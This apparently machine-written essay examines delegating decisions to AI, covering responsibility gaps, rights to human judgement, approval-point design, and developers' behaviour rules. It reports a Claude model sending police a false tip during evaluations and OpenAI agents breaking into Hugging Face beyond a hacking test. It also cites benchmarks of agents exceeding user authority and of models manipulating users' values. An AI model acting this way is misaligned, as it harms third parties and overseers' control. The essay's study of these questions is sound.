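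Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that message, but they could have foreseen that a model doing tasks on random pages would come across forms, and their list of prohibitions shows they had thought about harmful submissions. So there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias feared. There is still less blame than if a person had done the same thing, because someone who knowingly gives police a false account can be prosecuted, while Anthropic's staff could be accused of carelessness at most.

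Anthropic did answer for the tip, but late. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its logs on September 28. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic published an account two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), said it was changing its training, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Police called the delay unacceptable. Without the spam filter, detectives could have spent more than two months on a false lead before Anthropic, the only company able to explain the tip, knew it existed.

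### California's suit against OpenAI

The other case caused much more serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

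California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety. The state can therefore challenge OpenAI's choices, including its safeguards, without claiming that anyone there planned the break-in. No court has ruled on the claims. If California wins, the case will support the view that whoever delegates a decision must answer for it. If it loses because OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack, the case will be a real example of Matthias's gap.

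The suit also concerns explanation. Derek B. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. A company can pay damages without explaining what happened. An attorney general has lawyers and legal powers to press for an answer, but someone whose disability claim a computer has refused usually has neither. Before an office lets a computer refuse claims, it should therefore name an official who must explain each refusal and can reverse it.

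## The view that some decisions lose their worth unless a person makes them

Suppose the benefits office's computer correctly refuses the injured worker's claim, and a named official explains the refusal and could reverse it. Some philosophers think the worker may still have a complaint because no person weighed her case, even though they accept that a computer might decide better than a person.

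Their objections concern two different people. A defendant awaiting sentence might have a right to a human judge, whatever the judge would prefer. Someone choosing a present for a friend might lose something by letting a computer choose it, even though nobody's rights are at stake. The injured worker is in both positions. The office rules on her claim without asking whether she minds it using a computer, but she can decide for herself whether a computer plans her retraining.

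### Judges who could be in the defendant's place

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade people even when the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument mainly concerns judges and doctors, who have duties to the particular people in front of them. Those people deserve what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which is owed to everyone simply for being a person. A judge shows this respect by bearing the moral weight of a sentence. She considers what it will do to the defendant's life, makes the decision her own and tells him herself.

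In Susienka's view, a computer can't recognize a defendant as an equal, because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the computer's sentence doesn't do so either. Using the same computer for every defendant would treat them all alike, but nobody would have recognized any of them as an equal. Her complaint applies to correct decisions as well as mistakes, so it would remain even if someone closed Matthias's responsibility gap.

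The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas makes a related case about courts in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks discussions of computer judges focus too much on whether the rulings would match the law and too little on the process. The losing side should be able to learn the reasons for a ruling, and somebody should answer for it. Tasioulas also values reciprocity between judges and the people they judge. A judge who upholds a harsh eviction law has to live under it too, and may one day be a tenant. Better software might explain its rulings, but it could not provide this reciprocity. Tasioulas concludes only that replacing judges has drawbacks, and he allows that it might be right in some settings.

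Susienka also objects, less convincingly, that AI judges people by statistics, and writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But a doctor who tells a patient that nine in ten people with her cancer recover has told her something important. Judges generalise too, as when they assume that a man with a job and a family is unlikely to flee. And while an older risk score might use little more than a defendant's age, postcode and record, a language model can read his whole file.

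### Is there a right to a human decision?

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those that affect their liberty, health or relationships. She wants public debate to settle which cases qualify. Some laws already give people a right to human review, but she is asking what people deserve regardless of the law.

She names the legal scholar Aziz Huq as a supporter of such a right, although his article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) mostly argues against it. Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to reason about individuals, and harmful effects on others. He finds that none justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. This right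 would address unfair procedure, discrimination and loss of privacy.

Huq's conclusion makes Susienka's position harder to defend but doesn't refute it, since she claims a right only in some cases. A computer system can let the injured worker submit evidence and can give her reasons for its decision, and many human officials do neither. Susienka therefore has to show that human recognition matters a great deal by itself, even when the computer's accuracy, reasons and procedure are as good as a person's.

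In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to read about legal proceedings and rate their fairness. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision. Participants generally rated human judges as fairer, but they rated an AI that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

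The reasons for the gap are more damaging to the dignity argument. Participants favoured human judges mainly because they expected more accurate results and more thorough consideration, and less because they doubted that an AI would understand the party's perspective. If so, much of the public's preference is a belief about competence, and it could fade as computers build up a good record. The participants were only imagining a court case, though, and someone facing prison might feel differently. People can also suffer disrespect without noticing it, so the experiments cannot settle whether a computer judge would be disrespectful.

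### Officials who don't pay attention

A human decision does not guarantee recognition of the person it affects. In 2018 a federal appeals court described bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Humans made the decisions, but the hearings often lasted seconds, and officials told the people they were about to jail not to speak.

Susienka's argument is as strong an objection to such hearings as it is to a computer judge. It supports a right to attention, which a right to a human decision doesn't guarantee. If the benefits office has ten minutes of staff time for each claimant, it might show the injured worker more respect by letting a computer check her records while the caseworker spends the ten minutes listening to her.

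Susienka replies that turning to AI because officials are unfair means giving up on making them fairer. She also expects that governments using AI will have less reason to hire and train people. Both risks are real, but someone with a bail hearing tomorrow cannot wait for better magistrates. Still, one point in favor of human officials is that they have a duty to listen, which a computer does not. The officials in Harris County could have listened, and they failed in that duty by not doing so, though this may be little comfort to the person in jail.

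Not everyone wants another person to see them at their most vulnerable. In his lecture notes *Computer ethics*, Pinkert lists personal hygiene among the activities that people may prefer a machine to help with, because they sometimes need help but don't want anyone else around. A man who can no longer wash himself might find a machine more dignified than a stranger because nobody is looking at him, which is the same reason Susienka gives against machines. A claimant with an embarrassing illness might likewise prefer describing it to a machine rather than a caseworker.

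### What the judge loses

Susienka thinks delegation also degrades the person who hands over the decision. A judge who has to pass sentence keeps having to consider whether the law's punishment is decent. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped others escape slavery. A computer that predicted verdicts from the law and earlier cases would have convicted those defendants.

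This is a good reason to keep people in the courts, but it has more to do with public life than with the judge's dignity. A magistrate who handles hundreds of speeding fines a week hardly grows as a moral agent by deciding one more. Enough people need to decide enough cases to notice when a law has become cruel, but a person doesn't need to decide every fine.

### Gifts, crosswords and conversation

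Kuflik, who distinguished the six senses of "responsible", imagines a system called Gift-Perfect that stores information about the people its user loves. The user types "birthday gift for Mom", and the system works out what would please her, orders it and pays. The present may be better than anything the user would have found, but Kuflik thinks it still misses much of the point, because a gift should show that the giver has thought about the other person. Effort alone isn't enough, since a man can spend weeks finding something he would like himself without considering what the other person would like.

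His other example is a crossword. A computer that fills in the grid quickly and accurately is no use to someone who wants to solve the puzzle. Only the solver loses anything here, but a gift can also lose its worth for the person who receives it. A mother may be disappointed to learn that a program chose her present, though the present hasn't changed.

The philosopher James Lenman extends the point to art, conversation and work in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (2001). Weckert reprinted the essay in *Computer Ethics* (2007) alongside Moor's and Kuflik's papers. It opens with an imagined history of the future. By 2100, a program called BRANDENBURG VII has composed 24 million hours of extraordinary music, which would take about 2,700 years to hear. Human composers disappear, and then scientists. People stop talking to one another because they find software easier company,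 and eventually they stop having children. When aliens land in the year 3000, no people are left, but machines are still writing symphonies.

Lenman finds conversation an easier case to judge than music. In his story, computers easily pass for people by 2100, but something close to this has already happened. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model, then judged which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Lenman's argument doesn't depend on being able to tell the difference. He writes of the machine, "It hasn't got a life and it isn't interested in yours." Friends who hear about a pay rise are pleased, or perhaps envious, while a machine only produces the words.

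Lenman is less sure about art. A man who loses his Christian faith may still think the Bible beautiful and wise, although it is no longer what he believed it to be. If he then learned that Martians had generated it by computer, it would lose more of its value, but it would still have shaped two thousand years of history. He concludes that words interest people largely because people believe they come from somebody. This seems right for a love letter but less so for music. People are moved by landscapes that nobody composed, and a listener might enjoy BRANDENBURG VII in the same way.

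On work, Lenman argues that people need to be useful as well as provided for. He compares someone with no part in producing what a society consumes to the only guest at a dinner who could not bring a dish. Pinkert suspects this example is really about inequality, and asks what would be wrong with a dinner robots cooked for everyone. Lenman could reply that the guests would still miss contributing, but they could contribute in other ways, such as by being good company. Lenman's own proposal is also milder than his example. When machines reduce the work a society needs, he would rather everyone worked fewer hours than have some people stop working altogether.

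### Which choices are like a crossword?

One way to tell whether a decision loses its worth unless a person makes it is to imagine that a computer has produced exactly the right result and ask what is missing. A crossword solved by a computer lacks almost everything that made it worth doing, while a correct dose of medicine lacks nothing. Many people with diabetes wear pumps that read their blood sugar every few minutes and adjust their insulin automatically. The pumps take over many small decisions a day, and most wearers are probably glad to be rid of them.

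Most choices fall somewhere in between. Whether a retraining course would raise the injured worker's wages is like the question of the dose, and she loses nothing if a computer answers it. Moving in with her sister is more like the gift, because the sister may care whether she wanted to come or a program recommended it. The value of doing a task oneself also varies from person to person, since one man cooks dinner for pleasure and his neighbour cooks because the children are hungry. A list of tasks that nobody should delegate would therefore be wrong for many people.

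In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, covering 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it. Across all the tasks, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none".

On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). It was lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". Creative work was next lowest (1.93), almost level with medicine (1.95), so people were about as reluctant to hand over medical tasks, which resemble the dose example, as creative tasks, which resemble the crossword. The high score for communication is weak evidence against Lenman, because arranging an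 appointment by message is not the sort of conversation he wanted to protect.

People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, as Kuflik and Lenman would expect, but the link was weak. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with a drop of only 0.08 points in the amount of automation they wanted, compared with a rise of 0.47 for each extra point of trust in the AI. Here too, much of people's reluctance seems to be about competence. Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would want the AI to do the task, and concluded that many wanted it to do much of the work while they kept the final say. But people explicitly asked for review, approval or control in fewer than 9% of the answers, though the true share may be higher because they were not asked about control directly. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most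 participants already liked AI.

### An AI agent that speaks for a patient

Whether doctors should try to restart a patient's heart is a medical question, but unlike choosing a dose, it depends on what the patient thinks makes life worth living. In advance care planning, people record such wishes in case they later become unable to decide. Someone else then has to apply them, and relatives get them wrong in about a third of cases, according to research cited by Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*.

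Sim and colleagues built an AI agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o to see whether it could speak for the patient instead. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 told it which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then imagined being in five situations, from having a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. Each time, they first said whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons.

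Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 87%. This overstates how well it predicted their views, because its recommendation matched their own first answer in only 56 cases. In the other nine, they agreed after reading its reasons. Giving the group's most common answer in each situation would have matched 53 first answers, though nobody would have known the most common answers beforehand. In those nine cases, the agent may have helped people understand their own wishes or talked them out of those wishes. One woman said that it "give[s] me words that describe what I'm feeling", while a man complained that it was too agreeable.

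Participants disagreed about whether a person had to make the decision. One preferred the agent to her doctor, and to relatives who might want her to live "no matter what". Another recalled panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. Others thought the decision too painful to leave to a machine, or wanted a human witness because the process felt cold. One woman knew that resuscitation rarely works but mostly chose it for her children's sake, so that they would know somebody had tried.

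The sample was tiny and the situations were imaginary, though six participants had experienced a life-limiting illness themselves. The study does show that the alternative is often a decision by someone other than the patient, who can no longer decide for herself and may have no relative who knows her well. An agent that carries out her earlier wishes might then leave more of the decision with her than a doctor who has never met her would.

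### Choosing to delegate

A person who freely lets a computer choose for her is still directing her own life. Kuflik accepts this, as long as she keeps up the background oversight he asks of anyone who relies on a computer. Someone who lets a computer plan her meals, for example, and can stop whenever she likes has given up very little self-determination.

This is a strong argument against banning people from delegating their own choices. But a freely delegated choice still loses something, since a son who uses Gift-Perfect hasn't thought about his mother. The argument also doesn't apply to the injured worker's claim, because the office, not the worker, chose to use the computer.

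Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because human judges had treated them with prejudice. On her view, the right to a human decision would resemble the right to a jury, which defendants in many places can give up. But the choice has to be real. If the computer rules in two weeks and a caseworker takes six months, a claimant with no income will pick the computer, even if she thinks her dignity calls for a human decision.

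### When lives are at stake

Moor held that saving many lives can outweigh people's wish to decide for themselves, and presumably it could also outweigh their wish for a human to decide. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, as long as people recognise what they are giving up. Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 patients at a hospital die when a computer chooses their treatment, and 50 die when a doctor does. Few patients would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred risk of death so that a doctor could bear the burden of choosing.

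They may not have to give up either. Susienka wants a person to endorse the decision and tell the patient about it, and a doctor can do both after a computer has worked out the treatment. Sentencing is harder to divide. It depends mostly on what a particular defendant deserves, and counting lives saved can't show that a computer has judged that well. Whether he committed the crime is a different question, and an innocent man would rather have a computer acquit him than an attentive judge send him to prison.

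## The view that design can preserve self-determination

Some researchers think that computers threaten self-determination mainly when people build them badly, and that better design would let people use computers and still direct their own lives. For example, a hospital can have a computer work out a treatment and a doctor endorse it and explain it to the patient. These researchers think design choices like this could settle much of the argument about delegation.

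In *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) ask who should control what, and when. This is a better question than how much control people should have. The injured worker needs to decide whether to send her letter to the benefits office, but not how a computer formats it.

### Three practices that Friedman and Kahn criticised

Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn set out an early version of this view in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992). They criticised making computers seem human and delegating decisions or instruction to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that computers cannot be moral agents because they lack intentions. A design that makes a computer look like an agent therefore misleads its users about who is responsible.

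Friedman and Kahn proposed that designers let users handle files and objects directly, so that the computer does not seem like a person. A user who drags a letter to the trash can see that she threw it away, but if she asks a talking assistant to do it, she may feel that the assistant did. For decisions, they preferred open-loop systems, which recommend a course of action that the user may reject, to closed-loop systems, which decide and act without a person. They also wanted the future users of a system to help design it. A teaching program that picks each lesson and marks each answer raises the same problem, because the pupil may come to see the program as the authority on what is worth learning.

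Friedman and Kahn saw that a program meant only to advise people can end up making their decisions in practice. Their example was APACHE, which predicted whether patients in intensive care would survive. They feared that staff would begin to act on its predictions automatically, until even an experienced doctor found them hard to challenge.

Their remedy for computers that seem human has aged badly. People like language models largely because they can ask for things in ordinary words, and someone with 5,000 files to sort would rather ask an AI agent to do it than drag each one. Later researchers in this tradition have mostly accepted that people will delegate, and have tried to give them control over how they do it.

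### Value sensitive design and the cookie

Friedman's approach grew into a general method. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) describe three kinds of investigation that designers should repeat as a product develops. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the product affects and what the values at stake mean. In the technical one, they examine how the product's features help or hinder those values, and in the empirical one, they study the people who use it or are affected by it.

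Their fullest example is cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, often to recognise the user later. The researchers first drew five requirements for informed consent from work on medical and other research with human subjects. A website has to disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user has to understand them, be free from pressure, be competent to decide, and have a clear chance to say no.

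They then checked two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, against this list for the years 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved by letting users see more cookies and decline them in more ways. But neither browser showed users what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Both still accepted every cookie by default, so new users consented to all of them without knowing it.

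Next, the researchers rebuilt part of the Mozilla browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and green otherwise, and users could click on an entry to learn more or manage the cookie. Trials with users showed that if a browser asks for consent too often, people stop paying attention before an important request arrives, or they accept or refuse everything by rote. The team added "minimal distraction" to its original list of requirements for consent. Most people who have used the web since then have seen cookie banners that ignore this requirement.

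The method also makes designers consider people who never use the product. Friedman and colleagues call them indirect stakeholders and give the example of patients, whose privacy got little attention when designers built medical record systems for hospitals and insurers. The injured worker is in the same position if only caseworkers use the office's computer. Friedman and colleagues borrow another example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a computer that looks for benefit fraud by asking claimants many personal questions and comparing the answers. Claimants might find it very easy to use but still object that it invades their privacy.

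### Interfaces that make people think first

If caseworkers tend to accept whatever a computer recommends, designers can delay the recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they clicked for it.

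People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the designs that interrupted them than when they were shown only the suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, so if an office adopted one, the caseworkers who most needed it might benefit least.

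Later tests found another drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer first seems to have made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. That strengthens self-determination, but a patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate result.

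A designer could also leave out the recommendation. Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported in 2022 that people learned from an AI's explanation when they had to make the decision themselves, but not when the AI also gave them a recommendation. For the disability claim, a computer could show the caseworker that the worker's doctor limits her to sitting for an hour at a time, and let the caseworker decide what that means for the claim.

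### Approval points and adjustable limits

An AI agent needs a different arrangement, because it may take hundreds of steps while its user does something else. Suppose the injured worker uses an agent to prepare her claim. Her control over it could work like this:

1. She sets limits. The agent may read her medical reports and draft letters, may spend up to $20 on copies of records, and may not contact her former employer.
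2. The agent prepares an action, such as sending a form, as a command to another program.
3. Software outside the model compares the command with her limits and allows it, blocks it or pauses it.
4. If the software pauses the action, she sees what the agent is about to do and approves, changes or refuses it.
5. Her answer can adjust the limits. If she has approved ten requests for records, she might let the agent make the rest without asking.

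Because the check runs outside the model, the model can't send the form even if it misreads her wishes. But she can't list every action in advance, so a lot depends on whether the agent recognises when it should ask her.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with 156 short scenarios. Each gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one, the user has asked the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a generated image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently is harder to justify. The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether the action can be undone. Three computer science students gave answers, and ten models from five families answered every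 scenario five times.

The models matched the students' majority answer in 51% to 73% of scenarios. Each student matched the other two in only 74% to 80%. The models differed more in the kinds of errors they made than their overall scores suggest. In scenarios where most of the students would not have gone ahead, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went ahead 20% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55% of the time.

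Agreement with people was weak evidence of good judgement. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), compared with 46% to 71% for the models, so it mostly ignored the features that should matter.

Models were also more careful when judging an action than when carrying one out. Pochampally reran 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user a question, and every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two tests differed in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission or showed the proposed action. But real users rarely mention permission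 either, so the lower figure is the more useful warning.

These scenarios are invented, only three students set the standard, and newer models have appeared since. Encouragingly for the design view, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time when a written policy stated what needed approval. The worker should tell her agent to ask before sending anything, rather than rely on it to judge what is important. She may still leave something out of her instructions, as Anthropic did before its model sent police a false tip. A safer default is to block every kind of action she hasn't mentioned, but then the agent will interrupt her more, and the research on cookies suggests she will eventually click "yes" without reading.

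Asking first seems to help. Pochampally describes another new benchmark, built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and those that asked first overstepped less often.

### Meaningful human control

A system can have an approval button without anyone being in control of it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" in about 2013, and the phrase spread before anyone had defined it well. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers in Delft, proposed two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

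The first condition is tracking, which means that a system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a benefits office refuses claims from people who could do lighter work, for example, its computer should change its answer when the only lighter work is three hours from the claimant's home. One way to test for tracking is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the output changes, then change one that should not matter and see whether the output stays the same. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have failed this test because it averaged people's income and ignored when they had earned it.

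The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must know that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A caseworker who approves refusals without knowing how the computer reaches them doesn't meet this condition, though a manager who studied the system before installing it might.

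Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An insulin pump can be under meaningful human control while its wearer is asleep, and a system can lack such control even when a person is involved at every step. The two conditions are a better standard than counting human approvals, and they give designers something to build towards.

The difficulty is the word "relevant". A college's computer that earns a bonus for each enrolment may track the college's reasons perfectly, and a manager there may understand exactly what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to respond to moral reasons, so they could object that the college's wish for more fees is not a moral reason. But people disagree about which reasons are moral, and the two conditions do not settle whose view should prevail. Both conditions can also hold when someone other than the person affected by the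 decision is in control. For example, the benefits office could have complete control over its computer while the injured worker has none.

### Written rules for how models behave

Developers of general-purpose models can't design a separate interface for every decision, so they also write rules for how a model should treat its users. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its model Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude may express concern but should generally leave the choice to the user. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who depends on Claude for emotional support may welcome help finding other support too.

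OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's, though users can change many of the defaults. The model should point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's larger aims, but it should respect the user's final decision. Under rules for agents added in a 2025 revision, the user and the agent should agree on the scope of a task, including acceptable side effects, spending limits and when the agent must check back. The agreement must also set a time or condition at which the agent stops unless the user renews its permission.

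Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on September 14, 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This fits Microsoft AI's earlier statement of its aims, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which rejects "an unbounded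 and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

All three companies want people to be able to stop and correct their models. Anthropic's constitution even ranks not undermining human oversight above the model's other ethical aims for now, although Claude may object openly or decline to take part. But keeping humanity in control of AI is different from leaving a decision to the person it concerns. A model that shuts down on command could still talk the injured worker into a retraining course she doesn't want. The rules about users' own choices address that danger, and a company could follow either kind of rule while neglecting the other.

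### Do models follow the rules?

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether models follow their makers' rules. They split documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into statements and wrote 20 test prompts for each statement with an AI's help. Each company's model then answered the prompts and graded the answers. By this measure, Anthropic's models followed their rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Those models are now old, and the Anthropic document was the 2023 version of its constitution.

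The grades also depend on how strictly the grader reads a rule. One OpenAI rule required models to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. The graders marked down models that explained how to perform CPR, even though those instructions might save someone's life.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, examines self-determination more directly. It tests whether a model asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps social boundaries. Language models wrote the users' messages and scored the replies. Support for human agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, an important weakness that a single total would have hidden. More capable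 models were not consistently better, which suggests that developers will have to work deliberately on supporting agency. Because the users were simulated, the scores do not measure whether real people gained or lost control over their lives.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving program to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

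Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a sample of 1.5 million, that could still be over a thousand conversations, and people have far more conversations with AI than were sampled. The risk was concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

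Most of these figures measure the potential for disempowerment, because researchers can seldom tell from a single conversation what the user values or what happened next. A user who copies a message, for example, may have wanted to say exactly that. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly evaluating its own product, though the results were not flattering. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed or only the people sending feedback.

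### Defaults, profits and paternalism

Critics of the design view object that designers end up steering the people they claim to set free. Few users change a default, so whoever sets it chooses for most of them. Johnson's point that values enter ordinary decisions applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's worry about "hyper nudges", which use constantly updated data about each person to push them, almost unnoticed, towards what the company wants. It also mentions dark patterns, interfaces that trick people into things like buying extra insurance.

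Defenders reply that every product has some default, so refusing to design for self-determination leaves the choice to habit or the sales department. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek adds that laws, customs and objects have always shaped what people can do without fully determining it. His example is a lock that stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, which some drivers defeated with an air pump. The example is weak because being able to cheat a device is a poor sort of freedom. A better answer is that people can inspect, dispute and change a default if the designer discloses it. This answer works for someone choosing settings on her own software agent, but much less well for a claimant whom an office assesses by computer, unless the office gives her a say in how the computer works.

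Companies also have a commercial reason to encourage reliance. In the feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers use ratings like these in training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Buçinca's participants also disliked the designs that protected them best. A company that follows its customers' immediate reactions may therefore make its product worse for them without intending to.

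Defenders would blame this on what companies measure. Companies could ask users a month later whether they were glad they took the advice, and train on those answers. Employers and public offices can also demand approval points when they buy a system, and legislatures can require these points by law. All of this is possible, but defenders who propose it concede that good design needs outside pressure. Their view is more convincing about what people could build than about what companies will sell.

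The last objection, from the opposite side, is that an assistant can withhold help in the name of a user's freedom. It does so if the injured worker asks which of two courses to take and it replies that only she can decide. She may be exhausted, the deadline may be tonight, and a friend who knew as much as the assistant would tell her which to choose. A test that rewards models for leaving important decisions to users could encourage such replies.

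Defenders can agree with most of this. Sharma and colleagues write that deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself, and that losing a skill need not be either, as when people rely on satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars. An assistant that recommends a course can tell the user that its answer assumes she cares more about steady hours than about pay. She can then accept the recommendation in a few seconds or notice that the assumption is wrong. It is harder for a company to judge whether she would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant, because it has to guess what she would think in a calmer moment, but it could ask her in advance. She might want blunt answers about courses and money, but only questions in return when she asks whether to move in with her sister.

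## Do computers judge better than people, and how can we tell?

If a computer assessed disability claims better than any caseworker, Moor would have a strong reason to let it decide them. People who think that somebody must answer for a refusal, or that a claimant deserves a person's attention, would care less about the computer's record, though they could use it to see how many extra mistakes their principle would cause. Weizenbaum would hardly care about the record, because he objected to the grounds on which a computer decides, even when its decision is correct.

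### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas before ELIZA existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals with a simple statistical rule at predicting outcomes such as whether a student would fail or a prisoner would break parole. The rule did at least as well as the professionals in all but one study.

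Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but a friend knows that he broke his leg that morning. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. The friend should trust her own prediction, but an expert who finds such exceptions in half of all cases will do worse than the formula.

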